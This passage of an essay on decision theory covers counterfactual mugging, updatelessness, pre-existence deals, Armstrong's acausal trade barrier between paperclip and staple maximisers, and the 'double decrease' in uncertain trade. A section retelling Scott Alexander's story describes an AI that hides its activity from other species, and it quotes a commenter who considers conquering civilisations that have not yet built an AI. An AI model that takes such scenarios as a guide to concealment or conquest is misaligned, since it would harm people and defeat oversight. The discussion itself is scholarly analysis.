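| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Waiting for more information shrinks the expected gain even when one side is already ahead. At 80%, there are about 8,409 units to divide. If the next year's news is equally likely to move the figure to 70% or 90%, the average amount left to divide falls to about 7,685, because a move towards certainty reduces the gain more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. Forethought shows that this holds from any starting point, as long as both sides agree on the odds and neither can predict which way they will move.

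If the two sides disagree about the odds, a deal may be impossible. If each government believed it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and the demands would add up to more than there is to share. On these figures, no deal is possible once both sides put their own chances above about 92.5%, and governments in a race may well be that confident.

Forethought also describes deals between individuals. In one, Annie and Bob face an equal chance of a good case, where each owns 100 units, and a bad case, where each owns 10. Annie is indifferent to risk, but Bob dislikes it. If Bob promises her 30 units in the good case and she promises him 8 in the bad one, her expected holding rises from 55 units to 66, while the certain amount Bob would accept in place of his gamble rises from 31.6 to 35.5. In another, two people bet on a moral question that later research might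 settle, because one of them would have much more use for money if a particular answer proved correct.

An agreement to share power is hard to enforce because it has to hold even when one party becomes strong enough to ignore it, and no court has authority over the great powers. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same pace, so that each could punish a small breach before it became decisive. They could also build AI systems that would enforce the terms even against their makers, or set up a joint force to police the agreement. The first method fails if one side can develop a decisive technology in secret, and nobody has tested the other two. Renegotiating every twenty years or so would limit the damage from a bad agreement, but the side that had pulled ahead would demand better terms, which would remove much of the benefit of insuring early.

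Private deals have a different problem because much of the wealth at stake does not exist yet. The parties cannot put it in escrow, and common-law courts generally do not enforce the assignment of income from a contract that nobody has made yet.

People might also agree to such deals before they understand them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought proposes safeguards such as a cap on how much of their future resources people may stake, perhaps 10%, and a way to cancel deals that were unwise given what the parties could have known. Losing the bet would not be enough to cancel a deal. Forethought is confident that allowing some early deals, with the right safeguards, is much better than allowing none. It guesses that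 power-sharing between major powers is the most promising kind of deal but also the hardest to achieve.

### Counterfactual mugging

Bill, Rose and the two governments can all sign a deal before they know who has won. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an agent hears of the deal only after losing. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and now asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 after tails. The agent knows all this, and knows that Omega will never come back.

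Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and being the kind that refuses was worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs $100. Nesov stipulated that the coin lands tails in the overwhelming majority of quantum branches, so the agent cannot console itself with the thought of a counterpart who collects the $10,000.

CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Paying has no good effects, and once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying isn't evidence of anything good either. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy (a rule assigning an action to each thing it might observe) that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) recommends building agents that choose this way. An agent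 that chooses between policies must also set aside what it has observed when it compares them, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes clear. If it takes tails as given, it will still find that "pay after tails" costs $100 and earns nothing.

Updateless agents still respond to new information. Oesterheld gives the example of an apple that tastes foul. Anyone planning in advance would decide to throw away a foul apple and eat a good one, so an updateless agent does what everybody else does. It behaves differently only when a commitment made in advance would have been better than a fresh decision.

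This can happen without a supernatural predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. When her card is low, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half every time and she loses 25 cents. To get this smaller average loss, she has to hide her low cards even though showing one would save her 25 cents, just as the agent facing Omega has to give up $100 after tails.

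A symmetrical version of the mugging strengthens the case for paying, because the argument no longer depends on money the agent might have won but didn't. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the opposite result. Whichever way the coin lands, agents that pay end up with $9,900 and agents that refuse end up with nothing.

An early reply to Nesov's post raises a problem with committing in advance. Another being, "No-mega", might give $10,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse Omega. With the payoffs above, committing to pay Omega is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead is below about 33%. Nobody has evidence about how common either being is. Defenders of paying answer that the agent is facing Omega, so Omega's existence is no longer in doubt. But that answer relies on an observation, and an updateless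 agent needs a principled reason to use that observation while ignoring the result of the toss.

### Why an existing agent gains nothing by signing

Armstrong (2017), in a LessWrong post on "selling non-existence insurance too late", accepted that an agent with time to prepare should become the kind that pays, but denied that an agent taken by surprise should do so. Armstrong contrasted this with Newcomb's problem, where an agent that understands how its choice correlates with the prediction can switch to taking one box at the last moment and still expect to find a million dollars. An agent that first hears of the mugging after the coin has landed tails would lose $100 by switching and gain nothing. Armstrong saw no reason for it to undo its luck in having avoided a commitment that would have cost it money.

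Armstrong then replaced the coin with arithmetic. Omega now asks for $100 because 17 × 19 = 323. An agent may need a moment to check this, and could commit itself to paying before it finishes. Armstrong thought it clearly better to do the multiplication, confirm the answer, and keep the money. The same goes for facts that an agent can quickly recall, such as details of a favourite book.

This example is less decisive than it looks. Suppose the agent gave the sum a 50% chance of being correct, and Omega would have paid $10,000 if the sum were wrong. Committing at that moment would have an expected value of $4,950, while an agent that always checked first and then refused would earn nothing either way. Checking seems right mainly because the sum is so easy that it is hard to take the doubt seriously.

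The doubt is more serious in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, where Wei Dai (2012) made the outcome depend on the millionth digit of pi. The digit is odd, so an agent that wants only paperclips controls a universe that could produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If it had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. Before either knew the digit, both would have agreed that whichever gained control should hand it to the other, since a 50% chance of 10²⁰ is far better than a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. The agent that wants staples now asks the other to honour that agreement, although they never made it. Dai wondered how far such claims could go, and whether an agent might equally owe something to a rival because it once did not know that 1 + 1 = 2.

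A designer may have a good reason to honour such agreements even if the finished agent has none. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concerns a designer who must write a decision program before she can calculate the digit. She probably wants the program to pay even when it later has a proof that it has lost. This is compatible with Armstrong's argument, because the designer can still act while she is uncertain.

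Armstrong's main target was a deal for which there is never such a time. Suppose Omega tells an agent that it had a 50% chance of coming into existence with quite different values, V′, instead of its actual values, V. Some people argue that the agent should honor a "pre-existence deal" and devote some of its resources to V′, because it would have agreed to that before knowing which values it would have. In the most general form of this deal, every agent would serve a weighted mixture of all the values that agents might have had, including those of agents that never came to exist.

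The figures for Bill and Rose show the flaw in the offer. Suppose the agent controls 100 units, and *x* units devoted to V are worth √*x* by V's standard.

| | Before anyone knows which values will exist | Once the agent exists with V |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep everything for V** | 5 | 10 |
| **Share equally with V′** | 7.07 | 7.07 |

Bill could sign for the sake of 7.07 because he was alive when the first column described his prospects. For the agent with values V, never-existence insurance "always arrives too late", as Armstrong put it. Only the second column applies from the first moment the agent exists, and signing would leave it 2.93 worse off, since its supposed partner does not exist and will never give it anything in return.

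### How far the updateless reply reaches

Defenders of updatelessness can answer that the agent should judge the deal from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know which values will exist. A policy of honouring pre-existence deals looks better from there, and an updateless agent acts on the policy that is best from that point of view, so by its own standard it has lost nothing by sharing.

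But the usual argument for becoming updateless does not support this. Oesterheld argues that an agent who reasons correctly will foresee problems like the mugging and commit itself to being updateless about everything it learns from then on. The agent benefits from this commitment because it makes it while still uncertain of the outcome. The commitment therefore covers a coin that will be tossed tomorrow, or one that has landed out of the agent's sight, but not the fact that the agent exists with values V, which it was never uncertain about. A defender of pre-existence deals has to rely on other justifications for updatelessness, which do not depend on precommitment. Oesterheld mentions some but describes them as more complicated and not well established.

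Armstrong added that even if such deals bind an ideal FDT agent, an agent that had not accepted them would never gain by changing its mind. But it seems that an agent that already honoured the deals, and judged its policies from before its own existence, would also see no gain in stopping. Asking whether an agent would gain by changing therefore cannot decide between the two. Armstrong also argued that people, who are not ideal FDT agents and already have their values, have no reason to accept the deals themselves, and so no reason to build machines that would.

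Agents making a pre-existence deal must also choose which point of view to adopt. Bill and Rose know the odds of their coin toss, but all possible agents would have to agree on how likely each set of values was, and they could not learn this from experience. They would also have to decide whether they owe anything to agents whose existence is logically impossible.

### When an existing agent may still have a reason to sign

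Armstrong allowed several exceptions. One is that a large network of agents might have committed itself to pre-existence deals and to enforcing them on others. An agent that met this network could then benefit from complying, whatever it thought of the original argument, because the network had power over it, just as Bill pays when a court can make him.

An agent might also be unsure whether it is real. If someone had simulated both possible agents before either existed and let them negotiate, each simulation would have had good reason to agree to the deal. The real agent still gains nothing by keeping the deal, but an agent that cannot tell whether it is real or simulated may have reason to agree. Cooper and colleagues calculate that in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or a simulation used for the prediction expects to gain $499,500 by taking one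 box instead of both. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to put the million dollars in the box.

The same calculation applies to the mugging. Let *s* be the probability that the agent is a simulation Omega is running after heads to find out what it would do after tails. Paying then brings $10,000 with probability *s* and costs $100 with probability 1 − *s*, so a CDT agent should pay if *s* is above 1/101 (just under 1%). This assumes that the simulation cares about money that will go to the real agent, and that Omega might be running a simulation. Armstrong once thought it should make no difference whether a predictor simulates an agent or works out its behaviour in some other way, but by 2017 considered this a mistake. Cooper and colleagues are more sympathetic to the earlier view, suggesting that an agent should perhaps treat any accurate prediction of its behaviour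 as a copy of itself.

Finally, the other world may be real. If an agent with values V′ exists in another branch or universe, and the agent with values V cares about what happens there, each has something to offer the other. Armstrong regarded a deal between them as ordinary acausal trade, and saw no philosophical difference between separate worlds and parts of our own world that cannot affect each other. Similarly, if Omega tosses a quantum coin in the mugging, the agent that pays $100 after tails has a counterpart in the heads branch who receives $10,000. Whether to pay then depends on how much the agent cares about that counterpart.

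## Armstrong's paperclip and staple makers: trade with someone in the next room or the next universe

*Acausal trade barriers* (Armstrong, 2015) models trade between separate worlds with two agents who each make one choice. Armstrong was "still quite confused by acausal trade" and wanted a problem small enough to calculate. Armstrong was looking for a change to the agents' values that would stop them from trading, and found one that works only if the agents never meet.

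### Ten for the other or one for oneself

Clippy wants only paperclips and Stapley wants only staples. Every new paperclip, wherever it is, adds 1 to Clippy's utility, *p*, and every new staple adds 1 to Stapley's utility, *s*. Each agent can cooperate by making ten of the item the other wants, or defect by making one of the item it wants. Neither can affect the other, and both know all this.

| | Stapley cooperates | Stapley defects |
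|---|---|---|
| **Clippy cooperates** | 10 each | Clippy 0, Stapley 11 |
| **Clippy defects** | Clippy 11, Stapley 0 | 1 each |

These are the payoffs for the two caps with k = 10, except that nothing changes hands. The post does not explain why each agent is so much better at making the thing it doesn't want, but LessWrong's page on acausal trade has an example of how this could happen. An agent that mainly needs time might be in a world with little time and plenty of space, where it could do little for itself but a lot for an agent that needs space.

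Clippy values the tenth paperclip exactly as much as the first, and benefits from the trade only because it gets ten paperclips instead of one. By contrast, when Bill and Rose insured each other before a quantum coin toss, they gained from sharing the risk because they valued their first units more than later ones.

As in the game between twins, CDT agents defect because defecting is worth 1 more whatever the other does. They end up with one item each. An EDT agent cooperates if it thinks a matching choice is more than 55% likely. In Armstrong's problem a match is certain, because the agents are identical apart from their locations and utility functions. The only possible results are 10 items each or 1 each, so two EDT agents cooperate.

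### Beliefs that come true when both agents hold them

Armstrong's agents follow anthropic decision theory (ADT), which is meant for agents who may have copies or close counterparts elsewhere. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) explains how such agents could cooperate without being identical. A "linking" is a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. It is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to decisions that make it true.

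Suppose Clippy and Stapley both believe that they will choose alike. Each expects 10 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate and the belief turns out to be true. Now suppose they both believe that they will choose differently. Each expects 0 from cooperating, because the other would defect, and 11 from defecting, because the other would cooperate. Both therefore defect, and the belief turns out to be false.

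Armstrong points out that CDT agents also hold a self-confirming belief, that the other agent will choose as if the two decisions were independent. If both agents believe this, both defect, and neither has been wrong about the other. So Clippy and Stapley could share at least two beliefs that would prove true. Each agent earns 10 if both believe their decisions are linked, but only 1 if both believe they are independent. An ADT agent looks for self-confirming linkings and adopts them with any agent that would do the same. The linking has the same effect as the imaginary brand that compels its wearers to cooperate, but it doesn't require a common ancestor to have branded the agents. An ADT agent does not cooperate with a CDT agent, because the CDT agent would not cooperate in return.

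A follower of Lewis could answer that gaining from a belief is no evidence that it is true. Clippy's belief comes true only if Stapley adopts it as well, and Clippy has no way to check. Armstrong does not try to refute this. He makes the practical claim that agents who follow ADT can make gains that others miss, and he leaves open whether ADT is the ideal theory of choice.

ADT helps with the objection that exact copies have nothing to trade. Armstrong imagines two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". They share this principle but want different things. Clippy and Stapley could likewise run the same program to maximise "my item", differing only in the entry that names the item.

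Different values can still break the link between agents' decisions. Armstrong describes philosophers who may bet on whether the universe contains a vast number of people, including many similar philosophers facing the same bet. An altruist counts the other philosophers' winnings too, while an egoist counts only their own. The two would bet differently even if they believed they would bet alike, so that belief is not self-confirming. Clippy and Stapley avoid this problem because their situations are identical except that one values paperclips and the other values staples.

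Few real pairs would be so evenly matched. Suppose Stapley had a third option, to make six paperclips and one staple. If Clippy still made ten staples, Stapley would have 11 staples instead of 10, and Clippy would have 6 paperclips, which is worse than 10 but much better than 1. The two agents would favour different terms, and they could not haggle. Armstrong accepts that cooperation between unlike agents is a negotiation, and that ADT is incomplete until someone adds an agreed way to divide the gains.

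### The trade barrier

To break up the trade, Armstrong introduced an event X that switches Clippy on. X is almost certain to happen, but if it fails (written ¬X), Clippy never runs at all. Clippy's utility function then changes from *p* to

*p*′ = *p* − E(*p*|¬X)

where E(*p*|¬X) is the expected value of *p* if Clippy is never switched on. Stapley's utility changes in the same way to *s*′ = *s* − E(*s*|¬Y), where Y is the event that switches Stapley on.

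If both agents cooperate, there are ten paperclips. Had Clippy never been switched on, Stapley would not have known and would still have made those ten, so *p*′ is 10 − 10 = 0. If both defect, the only paperclip is the one Clippy makes, which would not exist if Clippy had never run, so *p*′ is 1 − 0 = 1. The same holds for Stapley, so both agents now prefer mutual defection.

Armstrong calculated only these two results, but the other two follow from the same payoffs.

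| Clippy | Stapley | *p* | E(*p*\|¬X) | *p*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The subtraction leaves only what Clippy makes for itself, so Clippy gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, whatever Stapley does.

This may seem puzzling, because subtracting a constant from a utility function never changes what an agent prefers. If someone calculated E(*p*|¬X) once, found it to be 10, and permanently wrote that number into Clippy's utility function, mutual cooperation would be worth 0 and mutual defection −9, so Clippy would still cooperate. As Armstrong remarks, the subtracted term feels like a constant but isn't quite one. It depends on what Stapley would do, and Clippy believes that Stapley's decision will match its own. Clippy must therefore subtract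 10 when it considers cooperating and 0 when it considers defecting.

A CDT agent treats Stapley's decision as fixed, so the term it subtracts is the same whichever act it considers. Defecting is still better by 1 after the subtraction. The barrier therefore changes the behaviour only of agents that link their decisions to those of others.

It also makes no difference how unlikely ¬X is, because the term is the number of paperclips there would be if X failed, unweighted by the chance of failure. One commenter, mako yass, suspected that Armstrong had left out the weighting by mistake. But if Clippy had a one-in-a-thousand chance of never being switched on, a weighted term would subtract only 0.01 under mutual cooperation. Cooperating would still be worth 9.99, against about 1 for defecting, so the trade would survive.

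An agent that already has *p* would have no reason to adopt *p*′, because if Stapley foresaw the change, it would defect too, and Clippy would have one paperclip instead of ten. But an agent that starts with *p*′ would not want to switch to *p* either, because mutual cooperation is worth nothing under *p*′. So even agents that can rewrite their own values need not all become acausal traders, and a trader has to allow for the possibility that its partner has a barrier.

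### What the commenters disputed

Petter, a commenter under the post, thought the result was trivial. Armstrong had replaced utility functions that gave 10 for cooperating and 1 for defecting with ones that gave 0 and 1, so of course the agents stopped cooperating. Armstrong replied that the formula, not Armstrong himself, had removed the 10. The formula removes whatever an agent gains from acausal trade and keeps what the agent gains by acting directly. Petter answered that this made the result true by definition, and Armstrong replied that all of mathematics is true by definition.

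Petter is right that the conclusion is built into the formula, but the formula still has a use. It would cancel Stapley's gift whether that gift were seven paperclips or five hundred, so whoever set up the barrier would not need to know which trades Clippy might find or what they were worth. Clippy would still have to estimate correctly what would happen in its absence.

Another reader, Luke_A_Somers, said the change meant valuing one's own positive impact on the amount of something rather than the amount itself. Armstrong agreed, and liked that the formula does this without having to define "I". A commenter called Transfuturist objected that this only moved the difficulty, because one cannot say what it means to switch Clippy on without saying what counts as Clippy. One could define X as somebody pressing a button, but the button might fail. Armstrong was happy to use that failure, in which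 someone presses the button and nothing starts. It is very unlikely, but one can still ask what would happen next. That seems a good answer for an agent that begins at a definite moment, but a weaker one for an agent that comes into being gradually, as a person does.

Transfuturist also suspected that an agent that values its own impact would take over others' work to claim the credit. Armstrong disagreed because the formula compares the actual world with one in which the agent was never created. The arithmetic supports this. If other makers would produce ten paperclips without Clippy, and Clippy replaced them with helpers who also produced ten, *p* and E(*p*|¬X) would both be 10, and *p*′ would be 0. Clippy also still cares about what happens after its death, because dying is different from never having run.

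JoshuaZ objected to the symmetry, arguing that real agents would never face matching choices because staples and paperclips need different resources. Armstrong replied that he had assumed symmetry to make the trade possible to model. He argued that since the barrier broke the trade without changing the symmetry, it should break other acausal trades too. JoshuaZ accepted this. Symmetry doesn't appear in the formula, which supports Armstrong, although one worked example doesn't prove that the result holds for other trades.

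Daniel Dewey asked the question that mattered most for the later work: when would an agent that accepts acausal trade behave differently from a CDT agent, if the barrier makes them behave alike? Armstrong answered that they would differ in acausal trade with "agents who can check whether you exist". Transfuturist wondered whether such agents could also tell if Clippy had *p* or *p*′, since otherwise the point seemed moot. Armstrong said they could estimate the probability, as in all acausal trade, and again admitted that he did not fully understand the subject.

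### Next room or next universe

The barrier works only if Stapley cannot learn that Clippy was never switched on. *“Fully” acausal trade* considers what happens when it can. In Armstrong's example, a player faces a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, who may be in the next room or the next universe. In either case, neither player can affect the other's choice. But players in adjoining rooms will interact after choosing, and Armstrong reported that the barrier then fails, though it still works against a copy in the next universe.

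Armstrong did not show why, so the following explanation is a reconstruction from the 2015 payoffs and the answer to Dewey. Suppose Stapley works next door to Clippy and makes ten paperclips behind a closed door, which opens when the work is finished. If Stapley sees that Clippy is running, it leaves the paperclips alone. If it finds that nobody ever switched Clippy on, it melts them down to make a staple. Without Clippy there would then be no paperclips, so the term that the barrier subtracts falls from 10 to 0.

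| | Next universe | Next room |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclips if both cooperate** | 10 | 10 |
| **Paperclips if Clippy had never been switched on** | 10 | 0 |
| ***p*′ if both cooperate** | 0 | 10 |
| ***p*′ if both defect** | 1 | 1 |

When the agents are in adjacent rooms, *p*′ equals *p*, and agents whose reasoning is linked cooperate again. Stapley does not have to be reliable at noticing Clippy's absence. If it notices in time with probability *r*, mutual cooperation is worth 10*r* to Clippy, which is more than 1 whenever *r* is above 10%.

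On this reconstruction, later contact can overcome the barrier only if Stapley can withhold or add something after finding out whether Clippy ran. If Stapley's paperclips were indestructible, Stapley could open the door and find Clippy switched off, but it could do nothing about the gift, so the subtracted term would still be 10.

Even with the check, the exchange is not ordinary trade, because Stapley looks only at whether Clippy is running. A Clippy that defected would keep Stapley's ten paperclips along with its own, so CDT agents would still defect, and cooperation would still depend on the linking. Suppose Stapley also looked for the ten staples and melted down the paperclips when there were none. Clippy could then no longer get 11 paperclips. It would have 10 if both cooperated, 0 if it cooperated alone, and 1 if it defected. A CDT agent would then cooperate whenever it thought Stapley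 was more than 10% likely to cooperate, because each delivery would depend on the other, as in barter.

Real neighbours can usually inspect the goods. A commenter on *“Fully” acausal trade* argued that trade with someone in the next room is mostly not acausal, because considerations of future interaction dominate. LessWrong's page makes a similar distinction, since agents in truly acausal trade cannot count on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. People in adjoining rooms may be able to rely on all three.

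Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to the same post, thought the phenomenon was exactly the same in both cases and only the circumstances differed. He would have called the next-room case "pre-causal acausal trade", though he described this as a minor quibble about terms. The reconstruction supports his view as long as Stapley checks only whether Clippy exists, because the agents then cooperate for the same reason in either place, but it supports the unnamed commenter's view once Stapley can check the staples.

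An agent can also learn more from trading with a partner in the next room than with one in another universe. Armstrong (2020), in *ACDT*, describes an agent that starts out with CDT but allows for possible links between its decision and everything else, then works out from experience which links are real. After playing against an identical copy in the next room, it would notice that the two always make the same choice, and would begin to cooperate. But it would never see a result with a partner in another universe. Armstrong compares this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the money goes to a charity that may not exist, and the player never sees the money or finds out whether there was a predictor. Such an agent could take up fully acausal trade only by generalising from cases where it could see the results. Armstrong leaves open whether its reluctance would be a fault or a merit.

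If Clippy were simulated without knowing it, the people running the simulation could see whether Clippy was switched on inside it and reward Clippy accordingly, so the barrier would not stop Clippy from serving them. Armstrong proposed making the agent care only about outcomes in a universe that follows the known laws of physics. The drawback is that an agent that really was in a simulation would then act as if it were not.

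### Bargaining with a model of a future neighbour

In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), the AIs that bargain are thousands of light years apart. An AI named 9-tsiak wakes near the centre of a galaxy more than two billion years ago. It reasons that it is almost certainly not the first AI in the universe, and that any older one would be far too strong to fight, so it decides to arrange a surrender on good terms. It has nobody to surrender to yet, so it builds a model of the oldest AI and bargains with the model.

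The model replies that the oldest AI would not know it was the oldest, and would have woken with the same fear. It describes two star systems a thousand light years apart. An AI that wakes in one cannot tell whether the other produced an AI in the last thousand years, because the news would not have reached it yet. Each would gain from a promise that whichever proves stronger will protect the other's values. Both might adopt an average of their values, or the stronger might leave the weaker alone in its own star system.

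Armstrong did not count this as acausal trade, because the AI uses a model only to estimate how others will respond when it deals with them, and those dealings will be causal. 9-tsiak needs the model because it must decide how to behave long before any meeting. When they meet, a stronger AI can look at what 9-tsiak has done and treat it accordingly.

Readers of Slate Star Codex noticed that the bargain depends heavily on the details of that meeting. Luke Perrin argued that if either AI could destroy nearly everything the other owned, they might split their resources equally. If the weaker AI could burn only its own star systems, the stronger could probably extort some resources from it. If the weaker AI could not destroy anything quickly, it could use its resources only until the stronger took them. Another reader, aphyer, pointed out that the bargain works as insurance only for AIs that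 value each extra star less than the last. An AI whose utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips would prefer a 50.001% chance of a universe full of them to a guaranteed half. Clippy is such an AI, so it would trade with Stapley but would refuse to insure itself.

The model also asks 9-tsiak to spare every species that might one day build an AI, and to hide all signs of its activity from them. In the story, this is why people on Earth have never seen aliens. 9-tsiak objects that beings who do not exist have no leverage. The model then threatens to destroy any AI that has not made this promise, if it does come to exist. A commenter called Loquat sided with 9-tsiak, arguing that an AI considering the offer already exists, and that an AI whose makers died before they could build it can never take revenge. Loquat thought it might be better to make peace with the AIs one meets and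 conquer everyone who has yet to build one.

Loquat's argument resembles Armstrong's case against pre-existence deals, but it doesn't remove the threat. 9-tsiak could be punished by any stronger AI that exists and has promised to punish such killings, even if 9-tsiak didn't kill that AI's makers. The network of enforcers that Armstrong allowed as an exception would work in the same way. Loquat doubted that an AI would start a war over this, since the conqueror might be richer and might win. If the expansion of space kept the two AIs apart forever, the threat couldn't be carried out, and 9-tsiak would have no causal reason to keep its promise.

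## Armstrong's separate rooms: uncertain partners and goods that cannot be traded at a distance

9-tsiak could expect to meet its neighbours one day, but the agents Armstrong modelled in a 2017 series of posts never meet and cannot be sure that their neighbours exist. The model has N separate rooms. Room *i* contains, with probability *q*ᵢ, an agent that wants to raise its own utility, *u*ᵢ. An agent can act only in its own room, where it can give up some of its own utility to raise someone else's. It may not know how many rooms there are or what the other agents want.

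Armstrong made several simplifying assumptions. N can be very large but is finite, because it is unclear how to rank outcomes spread over infinitely many unconnected places. Pre-existence deals do not count, so no agent owes anything to another that gives nothing back. One unit of *u*₁ is worth the same as one unit of *u*₂, and a fair bargain gives both sides the same benefit.

"Equal gains" has a meaning only if the agents' utilities are measured in comparable units. As Treutlein points out, multiplying a utility function by a positive constant leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. If Clippy's utilities were doubled, it would behave exactly as before, but its measured gain from every bargain would double. Armstrong took the scales as fixed and set aside the problem of negotiation.

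### The double decrease

Suppose there are two rooms, which may contain Clippy and Stapley. Clippy can help Stapley cheaply at first, but each further bit of help costs more. Once Clippy has raised Stapley's utility by *x*, raising it further costs Clippy *x* per unit. A gift of size *g* therefore costs

∫₀ᵍ *x* d*x* = *g*²/2

Stapley gives up just as much when it helps Clippy. Both know all this and follow FDT, so each chooses as if it were deciding for both.

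If both agents certainly exist, each should give until its loss from giving more reaches 1 per unit. Beyond that point, the giver would lose more than the recipient gained. Each therefore gives 1 unit, losing ½, and receives 1 unit, for a net gain of ½.

Now suppose each exists with probability *q*. Clippy knows that it exists itself, so it is unsure only about Stapley. If each agent's policy is to give *g*, Clippy expects to gain *qg* − *g*²/2, which is largest when *g* = *q*. It gives *q* at a cost of *q*²/2, and with probability *q* it receives *q* in return. Its expected net gain is

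*q* × *q* − *q*²/2 = *q*²/2

Halving the probability therefore cuts the gain to a quarter. Armstrong called this the "double decrease". A partner that is less likely to exist is less likely to deliver anything, and if it does exist, it gives less because it is equally unsure of getting anything back. Armstrong added that the result holds however agents should reason about their own existence, because it concerns only what happens as *q* varies.

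Contact would remove one of the two decreases. Armstrong did not make this comparison, but it follows from the same costs. Suppose Clippy and Stapley could each check whether the other room was occupied before giving anything. With probability *q* they would find each other, and each would give 1 unit and gain ½. Otherwise the one that existed would give nothing and lose nothing, so the expected gain would be *q*/2.

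| Probability that the partner exists | Gift without a check | Expected gain without a check | Expected gain with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

Being able to check whether a partner exists multiplies the gain from trade by 1/*q*, or tenfold at *q* = 0.1. The check reveals nothing else, so the two agents still need linked reasoning to cooperate, as they did when Stapley could look into the next room but didn't count the staples.

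Without a check, an agent has good reason to give less. If Clippy gave a full unit at *q* = 0.1, it would give up 0.5 for an expected return of at most 0.1. Even with the smaller gift, Clippy loses 0.005 nine times out of ten and gains a net 0.095 one time in ten.

The gift shrinks gradually because each additional item given requires the giver to forgo more of its own. In Armstrong's 2015 problem, each agent instead gave up one item of its own to make ten for the other. If Stapley existed with probability *q*, cooperating would be worth 10*q* to Clippy and defecting would be worth 1. Clippy would keep making ten staples until *q* fell to 10%, then stop altogether.

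### Bargains that soften or worsen the decrease

The double decrease also depends on how the agents weigh each other's utility. In a LessWrong post on decision algorithms, Armstrong first imagined a disembodied negotiator for each utility function, all bargaining before the universe begins. He thought it best to weight each function by the probability that its agent exists. With equal weights, a function whose agent had a one-in-a-billion chance of existing would count as much as any other, but would suddenly count for nothing if that chance fell to zero.

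If Clippy and Stapley are equally likely to exist, their weights are equal. Whichever of them exists gives a full unit, however unlikely its existence was, so there is no double decrease. But this is a pre-existence deal, and an agent that already exists has the usual reason to refuse it.

Armstrong then counted an agent's utility function only if that agent exists at some point. Clippy now weights Stapley's utility by the probability that Stapley exists, given that Clippy does. If the two agents exist independently, the original result still holds. If they cannot both exist, neither gives anything. By the same rule, if neither ever exists without the other, each gives a full unit, even if the pair was very unlikely to arise.

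This rule can produce a bad bargain for an agent that is rarer than its partner. Suppose Clippy exists with probability 50% and Stapley, independently, with probability 10%. Stapley loses 0.125 to give Clippy 0.5, but Clippy gives only 0.1, which Stapley has a 50% chance of receiving. Stapley expects to lose 0.075 and Clippy to gain 0.045. Armstrong noted that some agents will join a network only if they gain by it. If Stapley were such an agent, it would refuse these terms, and Clippy would lose its gain too unless they found other terms. Armstrong expected such agents to make any double decrease worse, since they drop out of bargains that other agents would have kept.

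Treutlein reproduced the double decrease in a model with many players of two types, which have different goals. All players have the same resources and can spend them on either type's goal. Each player thinks any other player is more likely to be of its own type than of the other. The players settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over no deal.

The result depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. The table below applies Treutlein's formulas to two cases. In the first, utility is the square root of the resources spent on a goal. In the second, utility is the logarithm of those resources, and each player has a billion units. The gains are percentages of the utility a player would expect if everyone pursued only their own goals.

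| Chance that another player is of the other type | Square root: share given away | Square root: gain | Logarithm: share given away | Logarithm: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9.4% |

With square-root utilities, players cut their gifts much faster than the probability falls, so the gains almost disappear. With logarithmic utilities, they cut their gifts only in proportion to the probability, because the first few units spent on a neglected goal are valuable enough to be worth giving even to an unlikely partner. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", in which resources are so plentiful that getting any deal at all matters far more than getting a larger share. The double decrease is therefore not a general law of acausal trade. An agent would need to know how quickly returns diminish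 for itself and its partners to decide how much its doubts should reduce its giving.

### Larger networks

Armstrong's result extends easily to more agents if all of them are sure to exist. With three agents, each gives 1 unit to each of the other two. It loses 1 unit in total by giving and receives 2, so its net gain is 1. With *n* + 1 agents, each loses *n*/2 and receives *n*, for a net gain of *n*/2.

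When one agent leaves such a network, the others lose what it gave them, but they keep the resources they would have used to benefit it and continue giving each other as much as before. The gain from trade falls in proportion to the number of partners, so there is no double decrease.

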